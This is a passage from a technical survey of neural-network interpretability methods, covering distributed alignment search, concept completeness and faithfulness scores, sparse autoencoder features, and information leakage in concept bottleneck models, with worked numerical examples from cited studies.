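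Swapping all the neuron activations in one layer gave −8%, meaning the model's preference for the right name grew slightly. But distributed alignment search found one direction within that layer that gave 46.7%. Removing the part of this direction that cannot affect the output reduced the figure to 13.5%. A direction found in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, gave 140.7%, and 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

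These comparisons give testers two quick checks. Swapping the whole layer shows whether it carries the signal at all, and removing the ineffective part of a direction shows whether the swap still works without it. Neither check is conclusive. A layer could contain two directions that both carry the signal but normally cancel out, so swapping the whole layer would change nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because their analysis suggests that such directions would exist in a great many layers.

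Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-neuron network partly supports the objection because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, describing its activations with different axes makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. But a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different parts of the model. Whether or not the 46.7% direction counts as an illusion, swapping its whole layer has almost no effect, so GPT-2 is unlikely to keep the order of the names there.

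### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search usually looks for straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. A network could store a concept in a curved or more complicated form, and a more flexible mapping might find it. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on how flexible the mapping can be, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task.

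This is because an unlimited mapping can work like a lookup table. The proof assumes that every input produces a different activation vector in each layer, so no layer loses information about the input. It also assumes that each layer has, for every possible output, an activation vector that leads to that output. For any swap, the mapping can then identify the inputs involved, compute the algorithm's answer and select a vector that makes the network output that answer. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

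Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task with the two names. They tested for an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. The IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so a perfect score can come entirely from the mapping. The mappings also fitted the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task, though less accurately.

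One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear mapping came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed the model's ability at the task. But it sometimes scored higher than the model did, so it too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues see the appeal of restricting mappings to linear ones but say they cannot justify it formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that, as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable of this kind non-linearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences seem to store information that way, so a linear search could miss information that a network stores.

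Linear mappings can also find false pathways. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Mappings restricted to rotations, a narrower kind of linear mapping, failed to find meaningful representations in the harder tasks. A simpler mapping therefore reduces the risk of a false match but increases the risk of missing a real one.

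Testing on new data addresses the lookup-table problem more directly. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on a set with no names in common, its accuracy was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem. For the Dallas example, a tester could fit the mapping on cities in some states and test it on cities in others. It is also worth repeating the search on a network with random weights, to measure how much a mapping of that type can achieve by itself.

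### What activates a unit and what it changes

Even when a network clearly uses a unit, the unit's label may not describe what the unit does. An SAE feature has a reading direction, which determines which inputs activate it, and a writing direction, which it adds to the activation vector. Labels based on the texts that activate a feature describe only the reading direction.

In the Dallas experiment, the "capital" features respond to the word in the prompt, while the "say a capital" features make the model more likely to name a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features, so the two groups are connected. They still need separate labels, because a label such as "capital cities" would fit either group and hide the difference.

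Liu and Deng calculated what each feature responds to and what it promotes from the weights alone, without running any text through the model. They compared a feature's reading direction with the vectors that represent input tokens, and its writing direction with those that determine the next token. They checked whether the best-matching tokens had something in common. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in the first layers often matched a coherent set of input tokens but almost never promoted a coherent set of output tokens. After the first third of the model, almost no features clearly matched input tokens, and in the last layer more than half promoted a coherent set of output tokens. The exact percentages depend on Liu and Deng's cut-offs, but the overall pattern changed little when they varied them.

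The input and output sides of features looked much more alike in Gemma-2 models, which use the same vectors for input and output tokens. How well an input label predicts a feature's effect may therefore depend on the model and the layer. An earlier "output-centric" method added the tokens a feature promotes to descriptions written by a language model. According to Liu and Deng, output tokens alone would miss the early Llama features, which are most clearly connected to the input.

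The researchers checked their predictions by deleting features from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They paired each feature that promoted a coherent set of tokens with one that did not. The two features were matched in size, came from the same layer and were active at the same point in the text. Deleting the feature with the coherent set changed the predicted token's score more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. A change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a token's odds relative to a token whose score stays the same, while a change of 0.02 alters them by about 2%. The researchers used the texts that activated each feature most strongly, so weaker activations may have different effects.

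Some features may affect which earlier words the next layer draws on rather than promote any particular token, and a list of input or output tokens would not reveal this. A label that describes what activates a feature may be enough for a person building a monitor, but anyone who plans to suppress the feature also needs to know what it changes.

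## Testing whether a set of concepts is complete

A researcher can find real concepts in a network, label them correctly and show that the network uses each one, yet still miss most of what drives its decisions. Suppose an auditor examines a network that screens job applications and finds units for education, experience and spelling mistakes, all of which affect the output. The network might also rely on gender. To judge how much gender could matter, the auditor needs to know how much of the output the three concepts account for together.

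Testing concepts one at a time does not show whether a set of concepts is complete. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) separate necessary concepts from sufficient ones. An animal has to be a cat to be a Persian cat, so "cat" is necessary for the answer "Persian cat", but it isn't sufficient, because cheetahs are cats too. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, TCAV measures how necessary a concept is. The completeness score measures how sufficient the concepts are.

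### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the score. It measures how well the network can still do its job when it has only the concepts to work with:

1. Run an input x through the network up to a chosen layer and record the activation vector.
2. Take the dot product of this vector with each concept's direction, and set any result below a cut-off to zero. The resulting numbers are the concept scores, v(x).
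3. Train a map g that turns the concept scores back into an activation vector.
4. Feed that vector into the remaining layers of the original network and count how often the final answer is right.

The completeness score is then

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance)

A_concepts is the accuracy with the best possible map g, A_network is the accuracy of the unaltered network, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten equally common kinds of scene with an accuracy of 0.90, and the concepts alone give 0.74. Guessing gives 0.10, so the completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. Without the correction for guessing, a set of concepts that carried no information would score 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11.

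The correction can fail when some answers are much more common than others. If 90% of emails are harmless, a map that ignores the concepts and always answers "harmless" is right 90% of the time. If the network's accuracy is 0.95 and the chance level is set at 0.50, that map scores (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.89. The chance level should therefore be the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

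Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts, and the set's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is "exclusive or", like a hallway light that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on, so each concept by itself scores 0, but the two together score 1. TCAV could miss both concepts, because flipping a switch turns the light on half of the time and off the other half. To divide the credit, the researchers average how much each concept adds to the score across every order in which the concepts could be added, which gives each switch 0.5.

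They also tried the method on a small network that labels movie reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8%. The most frequent words near one concept included "worst" and "awful", and those near another included "excellent" and "perfectly". Adding five phrases typical of the first concept to every review lowered the network's average score from 0.516 to 0.103. The explanation is much longer than the number of concepts suggests, because the map received four scores for each ten-word stretch of a review.

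Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that the formula compares the answers based on the concepts with the true labels, not with the network's answers. If the network and the concepts each give the right answer for 90 photographs out of 100, the completeness is 1, even if they are wrong on different sets of ten and so disagree on 20 photographs. A tester who wants to explain the network, including its mistakes, should use the network's answers as the labels, as Feng and colleagues do.

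### Random directions can be complete

A perfect score does not show that the concepts mean anything. In the three-neuron layer from earlier, the photograph of an airplane in a hangar produced the activations (2, 3, 1). Take three arbitrary directions: (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1). Their dot products with the activations are 8, 4 and 5. Anyone who knows the directions can recover the activations a, b and c from these three numbers by solving

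a + 2b = 8

b + c = 4

2a + c = 5

The only solution is (2, 3, 1). The same method works in a layer of any size. If C is the table of directions and h is the activation vector, the concept scores are v = Ch. When there are as many directions as neurons and no direction is a linear combination of the others, C has an inverse, and the map g(v) = C⁻¹v returns h exactly. The rest of the network then produces the same output as before, so the completeness is 1. Directions drawn at random almost always meet this condition. Restricting g to linear maps would not prevent this, because C⁻¹v is already linear.

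The argument holds exactly for the version of the score in Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, which uses plain dot products. The cut-off in the 2019 version loses some information, but if the cut-off is zero, a tester can recover it by adding the opposite of each direction to the set.

Kůr and colleagues prove a more general result, that any set of concepts that lets you rebuild the layer exactly is complete, no matter how it was found. They add that completeness doesn't show that the concepts mean anything. A low completeness score is therefore strong evidence that something is missing, if the map was trained well. A high score is encouraging only if the set is much smaller than the layer and scores much higher than a random set of the same size.

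### Stand-in models

A very flexible map causes another problem. If it takes a trained neural network to get from the concepts to the answer, a person who reads the list of concepts still doesn't know how the network reached its answer. Kumar and Ahuja build their definition of faithfulness around this point. They take the explanation E(x) of an input, pass it to a simplified stand-in model s, and compare the result with the network's output f(x):

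error = average over inputs of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

Here d is some measure of the difference between two outputs. The smaller the error, the more faithful the explanation. They set three requirements:

- The stand-in should be as simple as possible, since it represents the reasoning a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the output.
- It should use every part of the explanation. Many methods give each concept an importance for each class as well as a direction, and if the stand-in ignores the importances, wrong ones do no harm to the score.
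- The comparison should cover all of the network's outputs, not just the class it ranks first.

The SURF measure uses a stand-in for the network that multiplies each concept's activation by its importance for a class and adds up the results. With activations of 3 and 1 and importances of 0.5 and 2, the class scores 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.5. One of SURF's two error measures is the share of probability that the stand-in assigns to different classes than the network does. If the network gives 70% to airfield, 20% to hangar and 10% to runway, and the stand-in gives 50%, 20% and 30%, the error is 0.20, because 20 percentage points have moved from airfield to runway.

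Nobody knows the correct faithfulness score for a real explanation, but random concepts should score worse than good ones. Kumar and Ahuja tested this on a network that sorts photographs into 101 classes. Its last layer computes each class score as a dot product with a list of weights, so these weights form a perfect explanation of that layer. They started with this explanation, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the directions too. They compared SURF with a version of the completeness score and with the earlier measure published with a method called ICE, which rebuilds the layer from the concepts.

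| Explanation | SURF: misplaced probability | ICE's measure: same top class as the network | Completeness-type measure: same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random importances and directions | 0.883 | 3.3% | 97.6% |

The random importances did not affect ICE's measure because it never uses importances. The completeness-type measure ranked the explanations backwards, scoring random directions far above perfect ones. About a hundred random directions scored 97.6% in a layer of 2,048 neurons, so a trained map can achieve a high score with meaningless concepts even when there are far too few to span the layer.

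The 9.0% result is probably due to a failure of training. The perfect explanation already contains the network's class scores, apart from their scale, so a map that reproduces them must exist. The formula is defined for the best possible map, but a tester has only the best one that training found, so a low score can mean that training went badly. Kumar and Ahuja's version also gives the map one class's concepts at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues give it the concepts for all classes together, so the original score might have done better on this test.

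### What the benchmark found

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven methods that find concepts without labelled examples, allowing each about five concepts per class. None met their standard for faithfulness. On the 101-class network, an SAE did best but still misplaced 19.5% of the probability on average. Two methods that represent a concept by several directions at once, HU-MCD and MCD, misplaced 38.4% and 42.6%. ICE misplaced 62.8%, and the other three between 87.8% and 93.2%.

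Agreement is much higher when only the top class is compared. HU-MCD's stand-in agreed with the network's first choice 99.7% of the time, and ICE's did 98.9% of the time. That may be enough for a user who only wants to know why the network chose "airplane", but it would mislead someone who wants to know how close the network came to choosing "helicopter". On a network that estimates people's ages, the SAE's stand-in differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, while the network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years.

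Kumar and Ahuja offer two explanations for the poor results. Most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so the concepts they find describe other pictures badly. Some methods also achieve completeness by including a remainder that nobody can interpret, and the benchmark left that remainder out.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. SURF treats importances as multipliers, but in ICE and some of the other methods, they were designed to indicate how much a concept matters, so a bad result may be due more to a method's importances than to its concepts. For MCD, the researchers set the importances to the multipliers that suit SURF's stand-in. SURF is also limited to a network's last layer, where the network just multiplies and adds. For earlier layers, a stand-in this simple might fail even with the right concepts.

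### Concepts that preserve the predictions

One response to unfaithful concepts is to take the network's predictions into account when searching for them. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, start from matrix factorization, which normally favors whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not the network's answer depends on it. FACE adds a second term to the quantity that it minimizes:

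½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL(p, q)

A is the table of activations, and UWᵀ is the table rebuilt from the concepts. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much q, the predictions made from the rebuilt activations, differs from p, the original predictions. It is zero when p and q are identical, and λ sets the term's weight.

The researchers took photographs that a network had classified correctly and replaced the activations with versions rebuilt from the concepts. With CRAFT, an older factorization method, the network still classified only 40% of the train pictures correctly. With FACE, it classified 100% correctly in every class. On ImageNet, FACE had a lower divergence than CRAFT in one network (0.22 versus 0.40), but only slightly lower in another (0.22 versus 0.24). In the second network, FACE's reconstruction error was 0.50, compared with 0.30 for ICE, so FACE's concepts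 describe the layer less well overall.

A method that minimizes divergence would be expected to produce a lower one. Bhusal and colleagues' other evidence comes from deleting and restoring concepts, a test with the weaknesses described in the previous section. They did not test whether people find the concepts easier to understand, and they may well be less intuitive. For example, in pictures of people with gray hair, CRAFT's main concept showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features.

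Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, change the network instead. They place an SAE in the middle and pass only its reconstruction on to the later layers, so nothing can reach the output without going through the concepts. The layers are of a special type, called B-cos, that amounts to a weighted sum for any given input. The score for a class is therefore exactly

score = w₁(x)u₁(x) + w₂(x)u₂(x) + …

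where u is a concept's activation and w is its weight. In one picture of a school bus, the color yellow contributed 4.3% of the score. When the network mistook basketball for volleyball, the researchers could list the concepts that had contributed to both answers, such as balls and jerseys.

Achieving this completeness lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points. The concepts were also more consistent from picture to picture than the channels of the same kind of network without an SAE, scoring 0.37 against 0.09 on the researchers' own measure. In a study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as much easier to interpret than the channels.

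The sum is exact but not simple in Kumar and Ahuja's sense, because the weights depend on the input. Yellow may count for a lot in one picture and very little in another, and the formula doesn't show why. FaCT also explains a network built for the purpose. An auditor can't use it to find out what an existing network computes, because the new network loses whatever the SAE fails to capture.

### Short lists and complete ones

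People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so a useful explanation has to be short. Adding concepts usually makes a set more complete but harder to read. Researchers have often picked the number of concepts by habit, such as 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja suggest plotting faithfulness against the number of concepts and stopping where the curve flattens. For MCD and HU-MCD, faithfulness improved steadily and then leveled off. For four other methods, it improved only slightly or got worse as the number grew, so adding concepts does not make up for a poor method.

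Another solution is to keep a long list but show only the few concepts that matter for each input. FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 32 are active at any position in a picture. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests how much such a selection leaves out, in a model that bases its answers on concepts. Keeping only the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction gave an accuracy of 79.2%. That looks less impressive next to the 54.9% from three concepts picked at random among those that had counted in favor of the prediction, which is more than two thirds of that accuracy.

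### What an SAE leaves out

No label describes the part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to rebuild. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE that accounted for 85% of the variance using about 160 features at a time. A version whose directions could move only a little from their random starting points accounted for 79%. Even a version whose directions stayed random reached 58%, because it had 73,728 directions in a layer of 2,304 dimensions, so some of them usually fit the activation vector.

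The missing 15% could have little effect on the network's output. Kůr and colleagues prove that the error in a network's output is at most L times the reconstruction error, where L is the most that the remaining layers can amplify any change. In their test on an image network, the actual error was between a tenth and a quarter of that limit, partly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affected the output.

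But a small remainder can also matter a lot. Bhusal and colleagues point out that if later layers strongly amplify changes, a tiny reconstruction error can produce very different predictions. SAEs may also miss rare concepts. Those that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data mostly found the common features. Suppose a concept appears in one text out of 10,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance there. If all texts vary about equally, losing it lowers the total explained variance by only 0.001 percentage points. That drop would be too small to notice in the average, even if the concept triggered misbehavior.

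The remainder might also hold information that the network does not store as a sum of a few directions, or concepts that people have no word for. An auditor can at least test for a particular concept by training a probe on the remainder alone. An auditor can also run the network on the reconstruction and see which outputs change. Kumar and Ahuja note that the usual summaries of these changes are good for ranking SAEs but hard to interpret on their own, so it would be useful to also report the share of answers that change.

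### Reporting a score

A completeness score means little without the number of concepts, the type of map and the score of a random set of the same size. In this invented example, a layer has 512 neurons and a researcher has named 20 concepts:

| Directions | Linear map | Two-layer network as map |
|---|---|---|
| 20 named concepts | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 20 random directions | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 512 random directions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

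The named concepts score highest, at 0.85, with a flexible map, but random directions do almost as well with the same map. The named concepts' 0.41 lead over random directions with a linear map is stronger evidence. A flexible map does not always make such a difference. Kůr and colleagues found that training new maps reduced the output error by at most about 9% compared with the map that came with each method.

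Random directions are also a fairly easy baseline to beat. A harder one is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under very strict conditions, these directions are the best possible for a score closely related to the completeness score, although the method doesn't ensure that they are meaningful. If the 20 named concepts score about as well as the first 20 principal components, they summarize the layer efficiently, but the score is no reason to prefer their names. Concept scores can also contain information about things other than the named concept, a problem known as leakage.

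The report should also state the layer, the chance level and whether the labels came from real-world data or from the network's own outputs. Because the score is an average, the report should include separate results for any group of inputs that matters. If the job-screening network used gender in only one application out of 200, three concepts unrelated to gender could reproduce 99.5% of its decisions and miss all the gender-based decisions the auditor was looking for.

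## Networks trained on human concept labels

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose the concepts first, train one unit to detect each of them, and let the model answer only from the activations of those units. An auditor who searches a finished network for concepts works in the opposite order, and has to find the units, name them and then work out what the list leaves out.

### From photograph to concepts to answer

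Koh and colleagues introduced the standard design in 2020. It has two parts, a concept predictor and a label predictor. A common test uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for attributes such as "black wings". The concept predictor gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for every attribute. The label predictor, often just a weighted sum, predicts the species from these scores alone.

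This seems to guarantee a match. People chose the name of the "black wings" unit before training, so nobody has to guess what it stands for. Anyone can check the unit's accuracy against the annotations, and the model's answer has to depend on the concepts because the label predictor receives nothing else. Users can also correct a concept prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

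Designers can train the two parts in different ways. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels and never encounters the concept predictor's scores. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Joint training usually gives better answers, but it also gives the concept units a second job.

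### Extra information in a correct score

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a unit labelled with a human concept can encode something else. Its example, which is not a measured result, is a model that sorts photographs of celebrities into male and female, using "young" as one of its concepts. The unit for "young" comes to encode the name of a basketball team, because this helps the model answer "male".

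Suppose the unit scores most young people at 0.75 but young people in the team's jersey at 0.95. Both scores are above 0.5 and count as "yes", so the unit is never wrong about age. But the label predictor receives the exact scores, so it can use a higher one as evidence for "male".

Joint training can reward this. With the usual measure of concept error, −ln(score) when the concept is present, lowering a score from 0.95 to 0.75 adds 0.24 to the concept error. If λ is 0.01, the total rises by only 0.0024, so a slight improvement in the answers makes up for it. If λ is 5, the total rises by 1.18. Some models use scores without an upper limit, which leave even more room for this. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 become 6.9 and 9.2 on that scale, so two almost identical judgments about a concept can be far apart as inputs to the label predictor.

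Leakage occurs when a unit meant to encode only one concept also encodes information about the task or about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatments using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumor grade, which is how aggressive the tumor looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts, so the unit for tumor grade may also encode information about spread. A clinician who corrects the grade would then change that hidden information too.

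Leakage can occur even when the concept list is complete. Parisini and colleagues trained small models on two yes-or-no concepts that fully determined the answer, which was "yes" if at least one concept was present. With λ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept were still distributed more like the answer than like the concept.

### The findings of 2021

Two groups drew attention to the problem in 2021. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a score, to show that an accurate concept predictor can rely on features outside its concept. Here rival meanings fit the same labels, which can happen without leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the label predictor use information about other concepts or about the task.

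Rounding every score to yes or no removes the extra digits, but researchers disagree about whether it removes the leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite Mahinpei and colleagues for the finding that yes-or-no concepts also leak, though less. Parisini and colleagues say that, by definition, such models cannot leak if their two parts learn independently. Both claims can be true. In joint training, a concept predictor could mark irrelevant concepts as present for some species and absent for others, and a long list of these concepts could encode the answer. In independent training, the concept predictor receives no feedback about the answer, and the label predictor learns only from true concepts.

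### Measuring leakage

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as surplus accuracy:

leakage = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor that uses true concepts, 0)

For example, suppose 100 photographs have exactly the same concept labels, and 84 show crows while 16 show grackles. Someone who has only the labels does best by answering "crow" every time, for an accuracy of 0.84. If the model's accuracy is 0.90, its surplus is 0.06, and its concept scores must contain information that the true labels do not.

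Researchers have to estimate the best possible predictor, and if they train their estimate badly, the surplus looks larger than it is. A surplus of zero is also weak evidence that nothing leaks. In the experiment with two yes-or-no concepts, the best predictor is always right, so no model can have a surplus, however much its units leak.

Makonnen and colleagues measure information instead of accuracy:

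I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c the true concepts and ĉ the model's scores. The formula measures how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the answer once the true concepts are known. To estimate it, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the scores. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally followed the true trend. However, they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. The measure is also zero whenever the true concepts determine the answer.

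Parisini and colleagues avoid that problem by examining each unit separately. They measure the share of uncertainty about the answer that the unit's score removes, then subtract the share that the true concept removes. In the experiment with two concepts, suppose each is present half the time, independently of the other. The first concept then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. A unit that completely revealed the answer would remove 100%, so its leakage score would be 0.62.

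Another test is to train the model on meaningless concept labels. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the labels among the training images, giving each image another image's full set of concept labels. The labels kept their usual frequencies and combinations but no longer described the images. A model that answers through the concepts should then do no better than chance, and any accuracy clearly above chance is leakage.

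The images showed 100 kinds of object, so random guessing would score about 1%. A model with yes-or-no concepts scored 1.0%. A "label-free" model, which learns its concepts from another model's judgments of how well a description fits an image, scored 65.3%, about the same as with the right labels, so its accuracy hardly depended on what its concepts meant. The test shows how much a design can leak, but it doesn't measure how much a particular model leaks. Leaking may improve accuracy less in a model trained on useful labels.

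### Correcting a concept by hand

A tester can also replace a model's concept scores with the true values and check whether its answers improve. The answers should improve if the label predictor relies on what the concepts mean. But the predictor may instead rely on differences between scores, such as 0.75 for "young" on one young person and 0.95 on another. Setting both scores to 1 then removes the information it was using.

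Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that looked equally good by ordinary measures. For each model, they corrected every predicted concept and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a label predictor trained separately on the true concepts. The last column gives the difference in percentage points. Each cell lists the model with less leakage first.

| Test data | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall after correcting every concept |
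|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | 99.3% and 99.5% | 99.0% and 99.1% | 0 and 30.1 |
| Simple shapes (dSprites) | 99.3% and 99.2% | 96.5% and 96.5% | 0 and 13.9 |
| Objects in a room (3dshapes) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 0 and 67.4 |

In the last pair, both models got every concept and answer right, and only the corrections showed a difference between them. High concept accuracy is therefore no evidence that a unit encodes only its own concept.

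Park found that corrections also made the label-free model less accurate. On images of ten kinds of object, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 corrections in random order, while a model with yes-or-no concepts improved from 86.8% to 89.3%.

According to Parisini and colleagues, a model whose answers get worse under correction is certainly leaking, but one whose answers improve may be leaking too. This second possibility matters especially for concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one. They often receive random corrections during training, so they can respond well to correction while leaking a great deal.

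Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting one concept but not a related one can create a combination the label predictor never encountered in training. The predictor's answer may then get worse even without leakage. Correcting all the concepts, as in the table, avoids this problem.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

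*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the models' design. Training requires a unit's activation to be enough to predict its concept, but does not prevent the activation from containing other information. In principle, a unit could encode the whole picture and still satisfy the training objective.

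One experiment used computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The model had to identify the object's shape, but its concepts were other properties, such as color and size, which are almost no help. Two models that answered from yes-or-no concepts were right 29.7% of the time. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got every concept and every shape right, so the units labeled with colors and sizes must have carried information about the shape as well.

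The units retained information useless for the task. Their activations removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, compared with 42.7% for a network trained without concepts.

Almudévar and colleagues' repair is to add a penalty to the training objective:

γ × Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the activation of unit j before its conversion to a probability, tⱼ is a fixed target (3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent), and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes all photographs of birds with black wings toward the same activation. The researchers also add random noise to the activations, which blurs small differences.

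In the table, "extra information" measures what the activations reveal about certain unlabeled properties beyond what the true concepts reveal. It is the average share of the uncertainty about those properties that this additional information removes. For the rooms, the properties are the colors of the floor and walls. For the birds and everyday objects, they are attributes the researchers left off the concept list.

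| Test data | Measure | No penalty | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | Extra information | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Rooms | Answer accuracy | 100% | 100% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
| Birds | Extra information | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Birds | Answer accuracy | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Everyday objects | Extra information | 18.5% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Everyday objects | Answer accuracy | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |

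Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point, so the penalty did not remove the concepts. But it removed hardly any extra information about the everyday objects. In the rooms, the weak penalty seemed to remove most of the leakage, yet the model still identified every shape. The leakage measure was based on the colors of the floor and walls, so it did not detect that information about shape was still leaking.

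Other repairs restrict what the label predictor can use. Kalampalikis and colleagues let designers specify which concepts may influence which answers, so that "T-shirt" might depend only on "tops". Park keeps yes-or-no concepts but groups pictures by typical combinations of them. A black crown usually goes with a black throat, so correcting one concept also updates the other. On the bird photographs, Park's model was right 72.4% of the time before any correction and 96.9% after five, compared with 67.3% and 76.8% for an ordinary yes-or-no model. In the test with shuffled labels and 100 kinds of object, it scored 1.0%, which is chance. But the bird photographs are an easy case for a model that has to answer from concepts alone, because the full list of bird attributes was prepared so that it determines the species.

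### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that efforts to prevent leakage have gone too far. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model that can use only the listed concepts will make mistakes it could avoid by using information from outside the list. For example, if a list of animal features omits "scales", the model may be unable to recognize reptiles.

In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model with independently trained parts identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model, which added 500 unlabeled units to the 22 concept units, identified 73.3%. The two models detected the 22 concepts almost equally well.

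Large hybrids often ignore corrections because their unlabeled units can be enough to predict the label. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a second version of each training example, with every concept set to its true value, and also penalized wrong answers on that version. The hybrid then improved as a user corrected its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in the hybrid's label predictor with those in the strict model's. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about the same as between two training runs of the strict model. Without the additional training, 2.0 matched.

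This is good evidence that the hybrid used the listed concepts much as the strict model did. It doesn't explain the hybrid's advantage of 26 percentage points in accuracy, which came from the 500 unlabeled units. Many small weights on those units can add up to a large influence without any of them making the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the strict model explains no more while making many more mistakes. That is persuasive for someone identifying birds, but an auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender would still have to search the unlabeled units.

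Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The representation must retain the information about the answer that the listed concepts lack, and each concept's contribution must stay in the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects that concept. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that these conditions do not guarantee that a correction helps. A correction can do an arbitrary amount of harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds almost exactly.

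Suppose, for example, that the unit for "black wings" misses the wings of crows photographed against the sun, and an unlabeled unit responds to that lighting. The label predictor may learn that "no black wings" together with this lighting means a crow. If a user then corrects the concept to "black wings", the predictor may change its correct answer to a different bird.

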